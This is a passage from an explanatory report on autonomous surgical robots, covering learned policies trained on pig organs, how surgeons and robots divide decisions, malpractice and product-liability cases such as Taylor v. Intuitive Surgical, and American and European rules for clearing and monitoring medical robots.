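SRT-H learned from some 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in total, on only 34 pig gallbladders. That is about 530 demonstrations per gallbladder, or 31 repeats of each task. To reuse the tissue, the team altered the clips so that they did not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed, except in the last repeat. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident gave the demonstrations, although some press reports implied that surgeons did.

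Experienced surgeons make the same movements with the da Vinci every day, but researchers can rarely use them to train a policy, because training requires video paired with a record of how the arms moved. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *SurgVIL* that regulations and the robots' manufacturers often restrict access to hospitals' movement records. Plenty of surgical video is public, but it doesn't include these records.

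SurgVIL estimates the missing instrument positions from video. A program adjusts a computer model of the instrument until its rendered image matches each frame, then reads off the position. The average error is 6.3 millimetres for a needle driver and 9.5 millimetres for scissors, which is more than the width of the duct that the surgeon cuts. The estimates can still be useful because the policy learns from the change in position between frames, so a constant error cancels out.

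Chen and colleagues trained policies for two short tasks, picking up a needle and cutting a clipped tube. Some policies learned only from demonstrations on rubber or plastic models, and others also learned from the labelled video. Each policy had 20 trials in each setting.

| Task and setting | Change in success rate from adding video |
|---|---|
| Needle, on the practice pad used in training | −1.7 points |
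| Needle, on pig liver and gallbladder | +29.2 points |
| Needle, on chicken breast with fake blood | +14.2 points |
| Cutting, on the model used in training | +3.3 points |
| Cutting, on normal pig gallbladders | +41.7 points |
| Cutting, on abnormal or partly dissected ones | +23.3 points |

Video with estimated movements raised success on real tissue by 16.7 points. When the team kept the video but set all its movement labels to zero, success rose by only 2.5 points, so more varied pictures alone do not explain the gain. More examples alone do not explain it either, since doubling the demonstrations on the practice pad made the needle policies slightly worse on real tissue.

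The needle results are better evidence than the cutting results, even though the gains are smaller, because the video for the needle task came mostly from public recordings of da Vinci surgery. The video for the cutting task came from ImitateCholec, which the same laboratory had recorded on pig gallbladders like the ones in the test. Success rates on real tissue were still well short of perfect. Without the video, the cutting policies sometimes targeted the wrong tube.

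Laboratories can also ease the shortage by pooling data. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) is a large shared dataset for medical robots from researchers at more than 40 institutions. SurgVIL used GR00T-H, a model already trained on this dataset, as one of its starting points. Adding video helped GR00T-H less than it helped a simpler model with no earlier training, probably because GR00T-H had already learned from a lot of surgery. π0, a general-purpose robot model, did worse than both, so skill at household or factory tasks seems to transfer poorly to surgery.

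### A learned policy for bone

Robots that mill bone already follow a fixed plan well. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot that adjusts its movements to what its sensors show during the operation. They collected data from 21 knee replacements that surgeons did with a commercial robot, including scans, tracking data and 23,205 pairs of colour and depth images, and used it to retrain Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for images and text.

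The model controls the robot with short written commands to move, align or cut. A filter blocks commands that make no sense at that moment, such as a cut before the blade is aligned. Each decision takes about 0.3 seconds.

In seven trials on an artificial knee, the robot made 36 of 42 cuts (86%) within the 1.5-millimetre tolerance. Four of the six kinds of cut succeeded every time. The cut across the shin bone and one of the small bevelled cuts at the end of the thigh bone each failed three times out of seven. A knee replacement needs all six cuts, so the robot got the whole knee right in at most four of the seven trials, and perhaps in only one.

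Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The retrained model succeeded in 12% of cuts when it had only the scans from before the operation, 68% when it had only the live images and tracking, and 86% with both. So even with rigid bone, live images and tracking helped the model more than the earlier scans did. The tests involved no blood, muscle or skin, so they did not include the kind of tissue that ROBODOC injured.

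### Four functions, and who performs them

A single autonomy level doesn't show how a robot and a surgeon divide the work. In 2017 a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, split autonomy into four functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists them as generating possible actions, selecting one, executing it, and monitoring what is happening.

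| System | Generate | Select | Execute | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da Vinci | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Surgeon |
| TSolution One | Software and surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon, with sensors |
| STAR | Software | Person approves the plan | Robot | Robot and person |
| SRT-H, in the laboratory | High-level policy | High-level policy | Robot; people change tools | High-level policy; people stand by |
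| AI copilot, as proposed | AI | Surgeon picks the task; AI picks small movements | Robot, within limits | AI and surgeon |

Robots took over execution first, in operations on bone, and later some of the planning. People still handle selection for every robot that works on patients, and no system has completely taken over monitoring.

The last row describes the design that Wang and colleagues propose for endoscopic surgery. The surgeon might tell the copilot to hold back a flap of tissue. The copilot then works out how to place each instrument, watches how the tissue responds and makes the movements, and the surgeon can override it at any moment. Wang and colleagues say they want better assistance at Levels 2 and 3 and are not aiming for Level 4 or 5.

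Reasoning at length slows a copilot down. Wang and colleagues argue that it must respond in less than a second, and that making the model smaller and faster may also make it less reliable. SRT-H's three-second cycle was adequate for an organ that did not bleed, but a surgeon who has cut an artery needs a faster response.

Other research groups are working on one function at a time. Song, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SurgAM*, built a model for the generate function. Given an image of an operation, it marks where a robot could suck away fluid, place a clip or pull tissue aside. It learned from 1,915 video clips and guided a robot on models of a lung and a prostate. On average, the centre of the area it marked was off by about a tenth of the image's diagonal, which is one centimetre if the image shows ten centimetres of tissue from corner to corner. An error that size is acceptable for suction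 but dangerous when placing a clip next to the bile duct.

Robots could also take over the assistant's work instead of the surgeon's. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests general-purpose learned policies on suture following (managing the thread while the surgeon sews) and concludes that the task is a feasible target. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot lifts the liver and holds tissue taut on a model while a surgeon dissects. The same surgeon works in turn with the robot and with human assistants of different experience, so differences in surgeons' skill do not distort the comparison.

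### From pig organs to patients

Very little evidence has been published on learned policies in living patients. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reported in January 2026 that there had been no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in people. That claim should be taken to exclude robots that follow programmed plans, such as the bone mills and dental robots that have long acted alone in patients. The same review describes Level 3 robots on the market as able to sew and handle tissue, but the three that Lee and colleagues found mill bone, guide biopsies and harvest hair. In October 2026, another review, *From the operating room to the cloud*, still described the evidence for AI doing parts of operations as mostly preclinical.

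In December 2025, surgeons, engineers, companies and US agencies met in Indianapolis to plan a new research centre. *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) reports that they expected autonomy in medicine to come gradually and keep people central. They identified gaps in data, standard testing methods, regulation and training. The organisers had a reason to stress these gaps because they wanted money for their centre, but the shortage of data is also clear from the robots' results. ARPA-H, a US agency that funds ambitious health research, has a programme to develop autonomous surgical robots and also funded SurgVIL.

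Yang, Kang and colleagues suggest automating the hardest subtasks first and leaving the easy ones to people. Their example is a stroke caused by a clot in a brain artery. A specialist can pull the clot out through a thin tube, but many rural hospitals have no such specialist, and patients lose time being transferred to one that does. With modest training, local staff can learn to insert the tube into a blood vessel. Steering it up to the brain is the hard part, so the researchers would have a robot do that while a specialist supervises remotely.

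They also explain why surgeon-steered robots have struggled in this field. These robots make the doctor more comfortable but add cost and time without clear benefits for patients. Experience so far suggests that remote steering alone does not justify the price. Makers have still built their businesses on steered robots because autonomy costs more to develop and seems riskier.

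## Who is responsible when a robot harms a patient?

A patient injured during robotic surgery can sue the surgeon, the hospital or the robot's maker, and often sues all three. With today's robots the surgeon makes the decisions, so the surgeon and the hospital are usually held responsible first. If a robot chose where to cut, its maker would bear more of the responsibility, but the patient might find it harder to prove what went wrong.

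### Claims against the surgeon, the hospital and the maker

A claim against the surgeon is for malpractice. The patient has to show that the surgeon's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon and that this caused the injury. A bad result is not enough, because some injuries happen even when the surgeon is careful.

A hospital can be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it neglects maintenance, buys a robot without preparing its staff, or lets a surgeon operate before they are ready. It may also be liable for the mistakes of surgeons it employs. Many American surgeons are not employees of the hospital where they operate, so patients in the United States often sue the surgeon and the hospital separately. In England, NHS patients normally sue the NHS trust.

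A patient who sues the maker brings a product liability claim and has to identify a defect. A design defect affects every unit, while a manufacturing defect affects a unit that was not built to the design. The maker can also be liable for failing to warn users properly about a danger. American courts apply strict liability to many of these claims, so a maker can be liable for an unsafe product even if it took reasonable care.

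American courts generally let the maker of a medical product warn the doctor instead of the patient, because patients could not judge most of what is in a manual like a surgical robot's. The doctor, whom lawyers call a learned intermediary, then decides what the patient needs to know. If the maker warns the surgeon properly and the surgeon tells the patient nothing, the patient has a claim against the surgeon but not against the maker.

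### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

The best-known court ruling on a surgical robot concerns whether a warning to the surgeon also counts as a warning to the hospital. In September 2008, Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. Bildsten had done at least 80 open prostate removals but only two with the robot, both supervised, and this was his first robotic operation without a supervisor.

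Intuitive had advised surgeons to begin with simple cases. It told them to avoid patients with previous lower abdominal surgery or a body mass index of 30 or more, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and three previous operations of this kind, and Bildsten did not tilt him steeply because of his weight. During the operation Taylor's rectum tore. Bildsten switched to open surgery and another surgeon repaired the tear, but Taylor became incontinent and could no longer walk without help. He died in 2012, aged 67.

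Taylor sued the surgeon, the surgeon's partner and practice, the hospital and eventually Intuitive. All except Intuitive settled before trial for undisclosed sums (Associated Press, 2017). In 2013 a jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. The trial judge had declined to tell the jurors that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, and Taylor's widow appealed.

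Washington's Supreme Court sided with the family, six to three. Justice Owens (2017) wrote for the majority in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* that the state's product liability law requires makers to supply warnings "with the product", and the hospital had bought the product. Hospitals also have their own duty to patients because they decide which surgeons may use the robot, and they need to know its risks to set sensible rules. The learned-intermediary rule did not help Intuitive, since a doctor stands between the maker and the patient, not between the maker and the hospital. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

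Harrison had let Bildsten operate alone after two supervised cases, while one other hospital in the state required three and another required four. Expert witnesses said that surgeons become confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 operations. A better-informed hospital might have asked for more practice, or kept him from operating on difficult patients at first. But Bildsten had received the warnings, knew that Taylor was not an ideal candidate and operated anyway, so a warning to the hospital might not have prevented the injury.

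The court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial without deciding whether Intuitive's warnings were adequate. It told the trial judge to apply strict liability to the warnings. It also let the new jury consider whether the surgeon's negligence was a superseding cause, meaning a later act serious enough to relieve the maker of responsibility. Intuitive's report for September 2018 no longer listed the case among the company's lawsuits, so the case had probably ended by then (Intuitive Surgical, 2018).

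In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, Miller (2017), a lawyer at the Seattle firm Perkins Coie, called the decision an "unwarranted expansion" of the law. An article in Med Device Online (2017) urged device makers to persuade other courts that Taylor depended on unusual facts. The state's hospital association had also supported Intuitive, arguing that hospitals are not best placed to choose a patient's procedure. It may have had another motive, since a hospital that receives a warning is easier to blame for ignoring it.

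The ruling binds only courts that apply Washington law, and makers can easily comply by sending hospitals the same warnings they give surgeons.

### Burns, settlements and newer lawsuits

Many of the claims against Intuitive in the 2010s concerned one instrument, a pair of scissors that cuts and seals tissue with electric current. If the insulation on its shaft cracks, current can jump to nearby tissue and burn it. Intuitive withdrew a cover for the scissors' tip in 2012. In 2013 it recalled two versions of the scissors because of cracks that might be too small for users to see.

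Intuitive agreed with many patients' lawyers to pause the legal deadline for suing while the two sides negotiated. In April 2014 it announced a $67 million charge to settle claims over the scissors (Intuitive Surgical, 2014). It later reported about $38 million in further charges for parts of 2015 to 2018. The company denied liability throughout.

Other patients sued Intuitive Surgical, which faced about 77 individual lawsuits in mid-2016 and a joint suit in Missouri for 55 patients, according to the company's *Contingencies* (2016). Michelle Zarick, who said that a robot had injured her during a hysterectomy, sued for $30 million. She settled on confidential terms in April 2016, about two weeks into the trial, according to LexisNexis' *Zarick v. Intuitive Surgical Inc., et al* (2016). Two heart patients alleged that the robot had left metal particles that reached their brains, but a federal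 judge in Georgia dismissed their proposed class action, according to MassDevice's *Intuitive Surgical dodges class action lawsuit*.

Settlements leave no finding about who was at fault, so the few cases that judges decide are more informative. In January 2014, Yat-Min Chen removed Elmitha Pierre's womb using a da Vinci robot and the scissors that Intuitive had redesigned after the recall. Near the end of the operation, Chen noticed damage to the bowel. Another surgeon thought it was minor, but six days later Pierre became seriously ill. She claimed that electric current had escaped through faulty insulation.

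Chen saw no spark and no crack. Chen testified that a spark is so brief that it is hard to tell whether it came from the shaft or the tip, and that a spark from the tip would not indicate bad insulation. An instructor who watched the recording thought a spark was the most likely cause but, according to Chen, did not say which instrument produced it. Chen suspected the forceps, whose current might have passed through a metal suction tube.

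The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled for Intuitive without a trial in its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2020). Under Florida law, Pierre needed expert evidence of a defect, and a maker does not have to choose the safest possible design. Her side pointed to a monitor meant to cut the current if it leaks from the shaft, but the main standards bodies had never required one, and several other makers sold instruments without it. The judge refused to consider whether her particular pair of scissors was badly made because her lawyers had left a manufacturing-defect claim out of the complaint.

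Similar claims continue. In February 2024 Harvey Sultzer sued Intuitive in Florida, alleging that electrical current from a da Vinci robot had burned his wife's small intestine during cancer surgery and led to her death. He dropped the suit that July, according to Law360's *Sultzer v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2024). Justia, a court-case website, lists no outcome for a product liability suit that Tina and Troy Franklin filed in Mississippi in March 2024.

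About 93 product liability suits were pending against Intuitive, according to Sultzer's complaint, as reported in Orange County Coast's *Surgical robot burned wife's intestine and caused her to die, lawsuit claims*. That is only about a fifth more than in 2016, although surgeons were using the robot far more often. Intuitive (2026) still reported "a number of" such suits in mid-2026, without giving a figure, and disputes the allegations.

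### One injury at three levels of autonomy

During a gallbladder removal, the scissors might cut the main bile duct instead of the small duct that drains the gallbladder. The patient's legal claim would depend on who or what chose the wrong duct, even though the injury would be the same.

| Level of autonomy | Who picks the tube | Who makes the cut | Most likely target of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
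| 0 | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Surgeon, and the hospital that let the surgeon operate |
| 2 | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon if the mark was wrong, maker if the robot missed it |
| 4 | Robot | Robot | Maker, but perhaps also the supervising surgeon |

At Level 0, unless an instrument fails, the patient has to prove that a competent surgeon would have recognised the duct, as after laparoscopic surgery.

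At Level 2, the surgeon marks the small duct on the screen and the robot clips and cuts it. A recording of the mark and the robot's movements could settle many cases. Cases are harder when the surgeon marked the right place, but the tissue then shifted and the surgeon did not press stop. The maker could say it had instructed the surgeon to watch, and the surgeon could reply that a robot that cuts soft tissue should detect when the tissue moves.

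At Level 4 the robot identifies the duct itself while a surgeon supervises. Scissors can close in about a second, so the surgeon would have to recognize a mistake and stop the robot within that time. If the robot made this mistake in 0.4% of operations, a surgeon who supervised 100 a year would see it about once every two and a half years, after some 250 operations in which watching had seemed pointless. If no reasonable supervisor could have reacted in time, a malpractice claim should fail.

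The maker can still try to shift responsibility to the supervising surgeon by writing in the manual that the surgeon must be ready to intervene at all times. Such an instruction is fair only if the surgeon can follow it. A safer design would have the robot stop before any cut it cannot undo and wait for the surgeon to confirm that it has the right tube, though the robot would then no longer be working at Level 4 for that step. The surgeon would have time to look and good reason to accept responsibility for the choice.

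A learned policy creates a different problem, because investigators may be able to see what the robot did but not why. SRT-H, the robot that clipped and cut on pig gallbladders, plans in words, so engineers could store each instruction it generated. But its movements come from a neural network whose training produced no readable rule for telling one tube from the other. Pierre could not prove that a pair of scissors was defective, and a defect in a neural network would be even harder for an expert to identify.

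A patient might use statistics instead. Suppose the robot injures the duct in 4 of every 1,000 operations and surgeons injure it in 2. Of every four patients the robot injures, two would probably have suffered the injury anyway. Each patient can therefore show only a 50% chance that the robot caused the injury, and civil courts usually require more than 50%. A robot that injured patients less often than surgeons do would be even harder to call defective based on statistics, although it might sometimes make a mistake that no surgeon would make.

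American law may also protect the makers of more autonomous robots. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the design or warnings of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Devices with 510(k) clearance, such as the da Vinci, mostly lack that protection. If the FDA required premarket approval for a robot that makes medical decisions, a patient harmed by it might have no claim against the maker and a weaker one against the surgeon.

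### The EU's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive addresses some of these difficulties. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Under the new rules, software is a product whether it comes inside a robot or separately. A firm that sells a learned policy for another company's robot can therefore be liable for an injury, alongside the robot's maker.

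The patient does not have to prove carelessness but must show a defect, an injury and a link between them. Judges can order the company to disclose evidence, such as the robot's records, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The judge then presumes it unless the company proves otherwise. In the Level 4 example, this would help a patient who can show that the robot cut the wrong duct but not why.

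A maker also stays liable for defects caused by software updates it controls. A hospital that substantially changes a robot, perhaps by retraining its policy on local cases without the maker's involvement, may itself count as the manufacturer. Companies can still escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence matters for learned policies, although member states may restrict it.

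National laws, rather than the directive, cover negligence by surgeons and hospitals. Some countries' laws go beyond negligence. In France, a public hospital can be liable for defective equipment even when it is not at fault, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice let that rule stand in the case of a boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery.

### When a delivery robot knocks someone over

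When a delivery robot hits a frail visitor and breaks their hip, the legal position is simpler than in surgery. The visitor can sue the hospital for failing to keep its corridors reasonably safe, for instance if managers ignored earlier near misses, and can sue the maker if the sensors, brakes or software were defective. If an employee of the maker was guiding the robot remotely, the maker may also be liable for that employee's mistake.

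If a delivery robot injures an American nurse at work, workers' compensation would normally pay without proof of fault, and the nurse usually could not sue the hospital. The nurse could still sue the robot's maker. The learned-intermediary rule would not apply, because doctors do not prescribe delivery robots.

An attacker might use the flaws that Cynerio found in TUG's control server to drive the robot into someone. Under the new EU directive, poor cybersecurity can make a product defective, and the maker cannot reduce its liability to the victim by blaming the attacker.

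Delivery robots act more independently than the da Vinci, but responsibility for a collision is easier to assign than responsibility for a surgical injury. A robot clearly should not run into people, and nobody has to decide whether a competent surgeon would have made the same choice.

### Has liability held back autonomy?

Teleoperation helps protect robot makers from liability. The surgeon controls every movement and receives the warnings, and the maker can argue that the surgeon was a superseding cause of the harm, as Intuitive did in Taylor. A maker whose robot chose where to cut would lose much of that protection, so it has a reason to leave that decision to the surgeon.

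Past claims suggest that liability is a modest concern for manufacturers, at least with steered robots. The $105 million or so that Intuitive set aside for claims over the scissors comes to about $12 for each of the 8.5 million da Vinci operations performed by the end of 2020. That leaves out legal fees, insurance and suits that the company settled separately. Even if the full cost were ten times as high, it would be less than 4% of the roughly $3,300 that American hospitals pay Intuitive per operation. In the antitrust case, which involved no injuries, Intuitive agreed to pay hospitals more than four times the $105 million.

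Bad publicity might have cost Intuitive more than the claims did. In the first quarter of 2014, soon after the recall, its revenue was 24% lower than a year earlier. But part of the fall came from hospitals trading in older robots for a new model, and the number of da Vinci robots kept growing in the following years.

Intuitive Surgical reported that two insurers, Illinois Union and Navigators, sued to cancel its cover for claims made in 2013 and early 2014. They said the company had not told them how many patients had agreed to delay suing. Intuitive sued them in turn for refusing to pay. Surgeons steer Intuitive's robot, and the dispute was about disclosure rather than autonomy.

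The best example of a more autonomous robot that ran into legal trouble is ROBODOC, which milled bone. German patients sued over it, but its higher rate of dislocated hips was reason enough for hospitals to drop it even without the lawsuits. Other robots that do a task alone, including AquaBeam and TSolution One, have stayed on sale. Yang, Kang and colleagues write that makers chose robots steered by a person partly because autonomy seems riskier, but "riskier" could refer to harm to patients or the business as well as to lawsuits.

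The da Vinci lawsuits include no example of an insurer charging more as a robot's autonomy rises, or of a maker dropping a working function on its lawyers' advice. Either would be better evidence that liability holds back autonomy. In soft-tissue surgery there has also been little autonomy to hold back, because robots such as SRT-H have only recently begun to do parts of an operation themselves, on animal organs. Liability has had a clearer effect on smaller design choices. While claims over its scissors were mounting, Intuitive changed how it machined, inspected and tested their shafts.

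## How is the safety of medical robots and physical AI shown?

Before a company can sell a surgical robot, it must convince a regulator that the robot is safe enough for its intended use. In the United States, the evidence is usually engineering tests and a comparison with an older device, and the company seldom has to prove that the robot improves patient outcomes. After the sale, regulators rely heavily on accident reports, which are incomplete. Engineers developed these methods for machines that respond to the same input the same way every time. A robot that runs a learned policy may do things its makers did not list in advance, so showing that it is safe requires other kinds of evidence.

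### From risk analysis to clearance

Medical device makers analyse hazards using the international standard ISO 14971. Engineers list what could go wrong, such as an arm moving while the surgeon's hand is still, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They first try to remove the hazard by changing the design. If they can't, they add protection, such as a second position sensor in each joint, so that the arm stops when the two readings disagree. Warnings come last and are the weakest safeguard because they work only if people follow them. Intuitive advised surgeons to avoid very heavy patients, for example, but the surgeon in the Washington lawsuit did not follow that advice.

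IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment, requires manufacturers to test for leakage current and check that no single fault makes the device dangerous. IEC 62304 requires them to sort software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause, and to document and test the riskiest class most thoroughly. IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019, adds requirements for surgical robots, whose arms can move unexpectedly or lose power while their instruments are inside the patient.

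A surgeon using a robot that meets all these standards can still cut the wrong tube, because the tests don't cover the surgeon's choice of what to cut.

Most surgical robots reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The maker picks a device already on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Bench, animal or cadaver tests are often enough.

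The da Vinci's force-feedback instruments, which let the surgeon feel how hard they press, are a recent example. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) K253986*, Intuitive filed on 12 December 2025 and the FDA found the instruments substantially equivalent 89 days later, on 11 March 2026. They are in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, under a regulation written for endoscopes. Intuitive has 198 other clearances on record.

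To clear a new surgical robot, the FDA requires evidence that it is as good as a similar existing device, called the predicate, but not that it improves patient outcomes. A robot used for gallbladder removal, for example, does not have to produce better results than laparoscopic surgery. When the FDA cleared the da Vinci for performing surgery in 2000, it did consider patient data, comparing 113 people who had robotic operations with 132 who had laparoscopic ones. A study of that size can detect that a robot performs much worse, but it is too small to detect a rise in rare injuries.

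If Intuitive had needed a randomised trial for each of its 199 clearances, surgeons would have waited years for small improvements, and few of the trials would have been large enough to detect any difference. But the same clearance route also covers new uses of a robot, which may change the patient's risks a good deal even if the hardware barely changes.

The FDA has been slow to write down what it expects from makers of surgical robots. It issued a draft guidance 26 years after that clearance, in September 2026. The 50-page document covers robotic systems of all types, according to Fornell (2026) in *FDA shares draft guidance for cardiovascular surgical robots*. Finishing it is a priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic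 surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have already asked for changes, including limits on the cybersecurity requirements and answers about animal testing and simulation. The FDA also plans a separate guidance on the use of clinical data in 510(k) submissions, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

### Cancer and the 30-day view

In February 2019 the FDA warned patients and surgeons that nobody had established the safety of robotic surgery for preventing or treating cancer. The agency said it had generally judged surgical robots by complications in the first 30 days after surgery, but cancer can take years to come back.

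A trial published a few months earlier had shown that 30 days of follow-up can be too short. Women with early cervical cancer had either open surgery, through one large cut, or keyhole surgery, through several small ones. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the open-surgery group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 86.0% of the keyhole group. Only about one in six of the keyhole operations used a robot, so the trial is evidence against keyhole surgery for this cancer more than against the robot. But a robot that makes keyhole surgery easier would also have made the operation with worse results more common.

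The FDA repeated its caution about robotic breast removal in August 2021. In December 2025 it cleared the da Vinci SP, a single-incision version of the robot, for nipple-sparing mastectomy, which removes the breast tissue but keeps the skin and nipple. A patient-safety group has petitioned the agency to withdraw clearance for that use until long-term cancer results exist, and to restore the two warnings it removed in 2024. congress.wiki's *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675* (2026) lists the petition as open.

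Such results take years and many patients. The REAL trial of rectal cancer surgery needed three years of follow-up in more than a thousand people to find a difference in recurrence. If the FDA required that much evidence before allowing each new use, some patients would wait for a method that turned out to be fine, but under the present approach some may get one that turns out to be worse.

### Accident reports after the sale

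The FDA collects reports of accidents with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Surgeons and patients can report voluntarily.

The best-known study of robots in MAUDE is *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues. They found 10,624 reports about robotic systems and instruments from 2000 to 2013, of which 8,061 described malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. In 14.7% of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument had fallen into the patient. Another 10.5% involved electric arcing, the fault behind many of the lawsuits over Intuitive's scissors, and 8.6% involved instruments that moved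 or acted when they should not have.

In about one in ten reports, the team had to interrupt the operation, and most often the surgeon finished without the robot. There were about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 operations, a rate that stayed fairly constant from 2007. The combined rate of injuries, deaths and switches to another method was 2.2 times as high in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology. This difference is weak evidence about the robot's safety because the heart, chest, head and neck operations are more dangerous with any tool.

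The rate of 83 per 100,000 is almost certainly far below the true rate of harm during robotic surgery. In the Medicare studies of gallbladder removal, surgeons using a robot injured the bile duct, just one possible complication, in roughly 700 of every 100,000 operations. Hospitals and manufacturers seem to report an injury mainly when they suspect the device. If a surgeon misreads the anatomy while using a working robot, the injury may never be reported to MAUDE, even if the robot's design or the surgeon's inexperience with it contributed.

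Companies do not always report complications properly, even when people blame the robot. *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications* (2015), by Cooper, Ibrahim and colleagues, compared the FDA's MAUDE database with court records and news coverage, and found eight cases that companies had reported late, inaccurately or not at all. One of the researchers, Martin Makary, became head of the FDA in 2025.

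Lawsuits and news stories can raise the number of reports by prompting people to report old injuries, so a rising count may reflect more attention, more operations or more harm. Since 2018 the FDA has also let makers of many devices combine similar malfunctions into one summary report, which can cover dozens of events.

MAUDE is better for finding out how machines fail than how often. *Adverse Events Associated With Robotic-Assisted Joint Arthroplasty* (2022), by Pagani and colleagues, used it to study robots that help replace knees and hips. About three in ten of the knee reports described unexpected movement of the robotic arm. Engineers can investigate that problem without knowing its rate. To calculate a rate, researchers need data on every operation, including the ones that went well. The robots log much of this data, but their manufacturers hold most of the logs.

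### Attacks on networks

An attacker who gained access to a robot's controls could cause harm that an ordinary fault would not. Since 2023, American law has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, along with a list of the software inside. The flaws in the server that controls TUG delivery robots show that the risk is real, but those rules don't cover TUG because it is not a medical device.

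On 12 March 2026 Intuitive disclosed that someone had used a phishing message to trick an employee and enter its internal business network. The intruder got customers' business and contact details, as well as employee and company data. Intuitive (2026) says the attack did not affect the da Vinci because the company's office software, factories and robots run on separate networks, and hospitals run their own. The following month the company said the incident was contained and its financial effect was insignificant, MedTech Dive reported.

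These assurances come from Intuitive, but they describe a sound design. Keeping the networks apart means that one stolen password does not give anyone control of a robot. Keeping them apart gets harder as makers add remote surgery, software updates over the network and cloud services that learn from recorded operations, since each needs a connection.

### When the behaviour comes from training

Engineers write the rules for how a conventional robot moves, then test and sell that version. The maker of a learned policy will usually want to retrain it as more examples arrive. Each retraining can change the robot's behaviour in any situation, including those the new examples didn't cover. SAGES, an American society of keyhole surgeons, argues that current device classes suit products with fixed functions better than machines that combine hardware, software and AI.

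The FDA reviews some changes to a device before the maker carries them out. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what the maker should describe when it first applies to sell the device: the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they could have. If the FDA accepts this plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

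A robot that clips the duct to the gallbladder might have a plan that lets the maker retrain it on video from new hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find the right duct in 3,000 recorded operations that were not used to train it, and to do no worse than the old version on inflamed gallbladders. The plan would not let the maker change the robot from suggesting cuts to making them, because that would change its purpose.

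If the maker tries twenty retrained versions on the same 3,000 test recordings and keeps the best, that version will have won partly because it happened to suit those recordings. Fresh recordings for each release would avoid this, but the maker would have to collect them.

Other parts of the American approach are still drafts. The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, covering them from design to monitoring after sale, and Taylor reports that the agency wants to finish it in fiscal 2027. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Its paper proposes judging a device on two scales, one for how independently it acts and one for how serious a wrong output would be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports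 the two scales but wants them refined.

The two scales, independence and consequence, suit robots well. A da Vinci steered by a surgeon is low on independence and high on consequence. A robot that only moves the camera is more independent, but its mistakes are mostly harmless. A robot that decides which tube to cut and then cuts it is high on both, and no maker has yet asked patients to accept a learned policy doing this in soft tissue.

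Regulators allow machines to act alone on patients when the evidence is good enough. FDA slides list insulin pumps that adjust the dose and implanted heart devices that correct an abnormal rhythm as examples of autonomous devices. An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock without human approval, but it monitors one signal and has one main response, so engineers can test it against thousands of recorded heart rhythms. A robot operating among loops of bowel can encounter far more situations and respond in far more ways.

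IEC/TR 60601-4-1, the technical report that divides autonomy into four functions, gives advice but no pass mark, so a maker who follows it fully must still decide how much testing each function needs. The FDA held a two-day workshop on evaluating autonomous and remotely operated robots from 2 December 2026, according to its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026). The agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

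### European rules and their dates

In the European Union, a surgical robot needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. Because of the robot's risk level, an independent company called a notified body checks the maker's quality system and technical documents. The maker must also evaluate clinical evidence and show that the benefits outweigh the risks in light of current medical practice. This requirement is broader than showing equivalence to an older device, but it doesn't require a trial in which the robot outperforms laparoscopy.

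The AI Act adds duties for AI that works as a medical device, or as a safety component of one, when a notified body has to assess the device. It classes these systems as high-risk and requires their makers to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure.

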